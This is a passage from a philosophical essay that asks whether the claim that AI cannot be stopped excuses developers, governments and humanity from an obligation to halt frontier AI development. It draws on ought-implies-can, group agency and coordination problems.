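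But the excuse works only for someone who is unable to act. *A Logic of Inability* (2026) compares inability to a locked door, which makes a person unable to enter, not merely unwilling. It also treats inability as a substantive condition, not just the absence of an ability. On this view, someone who says that AI cannot be stopped should be able to identify the obstacle. If the obstacle is the speaker's own intention to carry on, he is no more unable to stop than a man who has decided to stay in bed is unable to get up.

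A single developer has the best claim to be excused by inability. It can't halt the whole field, so it has no duty to do so. But this doesn't excuse it from stopping its own training, which it can do. It may argue that stopping would be useless because its rivals would carry on. On Goodin's test, this excuses it only if it would stop if they did. A developer that lobbied against every agreement that would make its rivals stop would find it hard to claim this. A developer's employees are in a similar position, since each can support an agreement even if none can bring one about.

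The American and Chinese governments have a weaker excuse. Either can truthfully say that it can't halt frontier AI worldwide while the other refuses. But if both refuse outright, they can't jointly claim that their refusals make them unable to halt it. They can cite the lack of inspection tools, but that excuse gets weaker the longer they neglect to develop them. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* describes nations as desperately competing for investment from the AI companies. Losing that investment would make restricting the companies costly, but not more difficult in the sense that Stemplowska thinks matters for feasibility.

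States are also group agents, so someone who accepts the agency principle can still say that states have obligations. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life gives states an international obligation to address the threat from AI, and that scientific uncertainty about the threat does not justify inaction. But it doesn't conclude that states must halt development, because it considers the benefits of AI too great to forgo. Refuting the excuse would not by itself show that anyone has a duty to halt AI.

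Most other people can do very little about frontier training. Persson and Hedlund infer from "ought implies can" that those with little knowledge, money or power can't have much responsibility for guiding AI. They add that ability can change, so if there are independent moral reasons for such people to have more responsibility, they may have a duty to become more able, and others may have a duty to help them. They also suggest that "can" implies "ought" to some degree when everyone agrees on what should be done and the only question is who should do it. They are writing about steering AI in a good direction. A halt doesn't meet their condition, because people disagree about whether it should happen.

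As for humanity as a whole, the three verdicts have different consequences:

- If the claim is true, humanity may have an obligation to halt AI, but only if a group that can't make decisions can have obligations, which Collins denies and Wringe accepts.
- If the claim is false, nobody can owe a halt today, but some people may still have a duty to make one possible.
- If the claim is ill-formed, humanity has neither an obligation nor an excuse, and we have to ask what particular governments, firms and people should do.

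### Can saying it make it true?

Repeatedly saying that AI cannot be stopped might unintentionally demoralise a group in the way Wringe worries about. On Pinkert's account, this could remove the group's ability to stop AI by making people lose sight of any plan. On Collins's account, it would only make people less likely to use that ability.

Speeches about whether AI can be halted could make a difference either way. In the example with inspections, each government does better by halting only if it thinks the other is more than 80 per cent likely to halt. Suppose each puts the chance at 85 per cent. If speeches about the inevitability of AI lowered both estimates to 75 per cent, both governments would carry on, even though their inspectors, chips and preferences had not changed.

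Public statements can also raise people's confidence in one another. The organisers of the 2025 statement on superintelligence wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures opposed a rush to build it. thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64 per cent of respondents in the organisers' own polling agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. A politician who privately favours a ban may learn from such figures that others share her view. But the figures come from a campaign for the ban, and neither government can learn from them whether the other would keep an agreement.

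According to Wringe, Philip Pettit thinks it can make sense to blame a group that is not yet a responsible agent, because the blame may help to turn it into one. A campaigner who tells a crowd "we can still stop this" may likewise be trying to recruit people into a group that could act, rather than describing one that already exists. That could be a good reason to make the claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true. The claim can also backfire, because people who hear only that there is still time may put off building the means of inspection until it is too late to use them.
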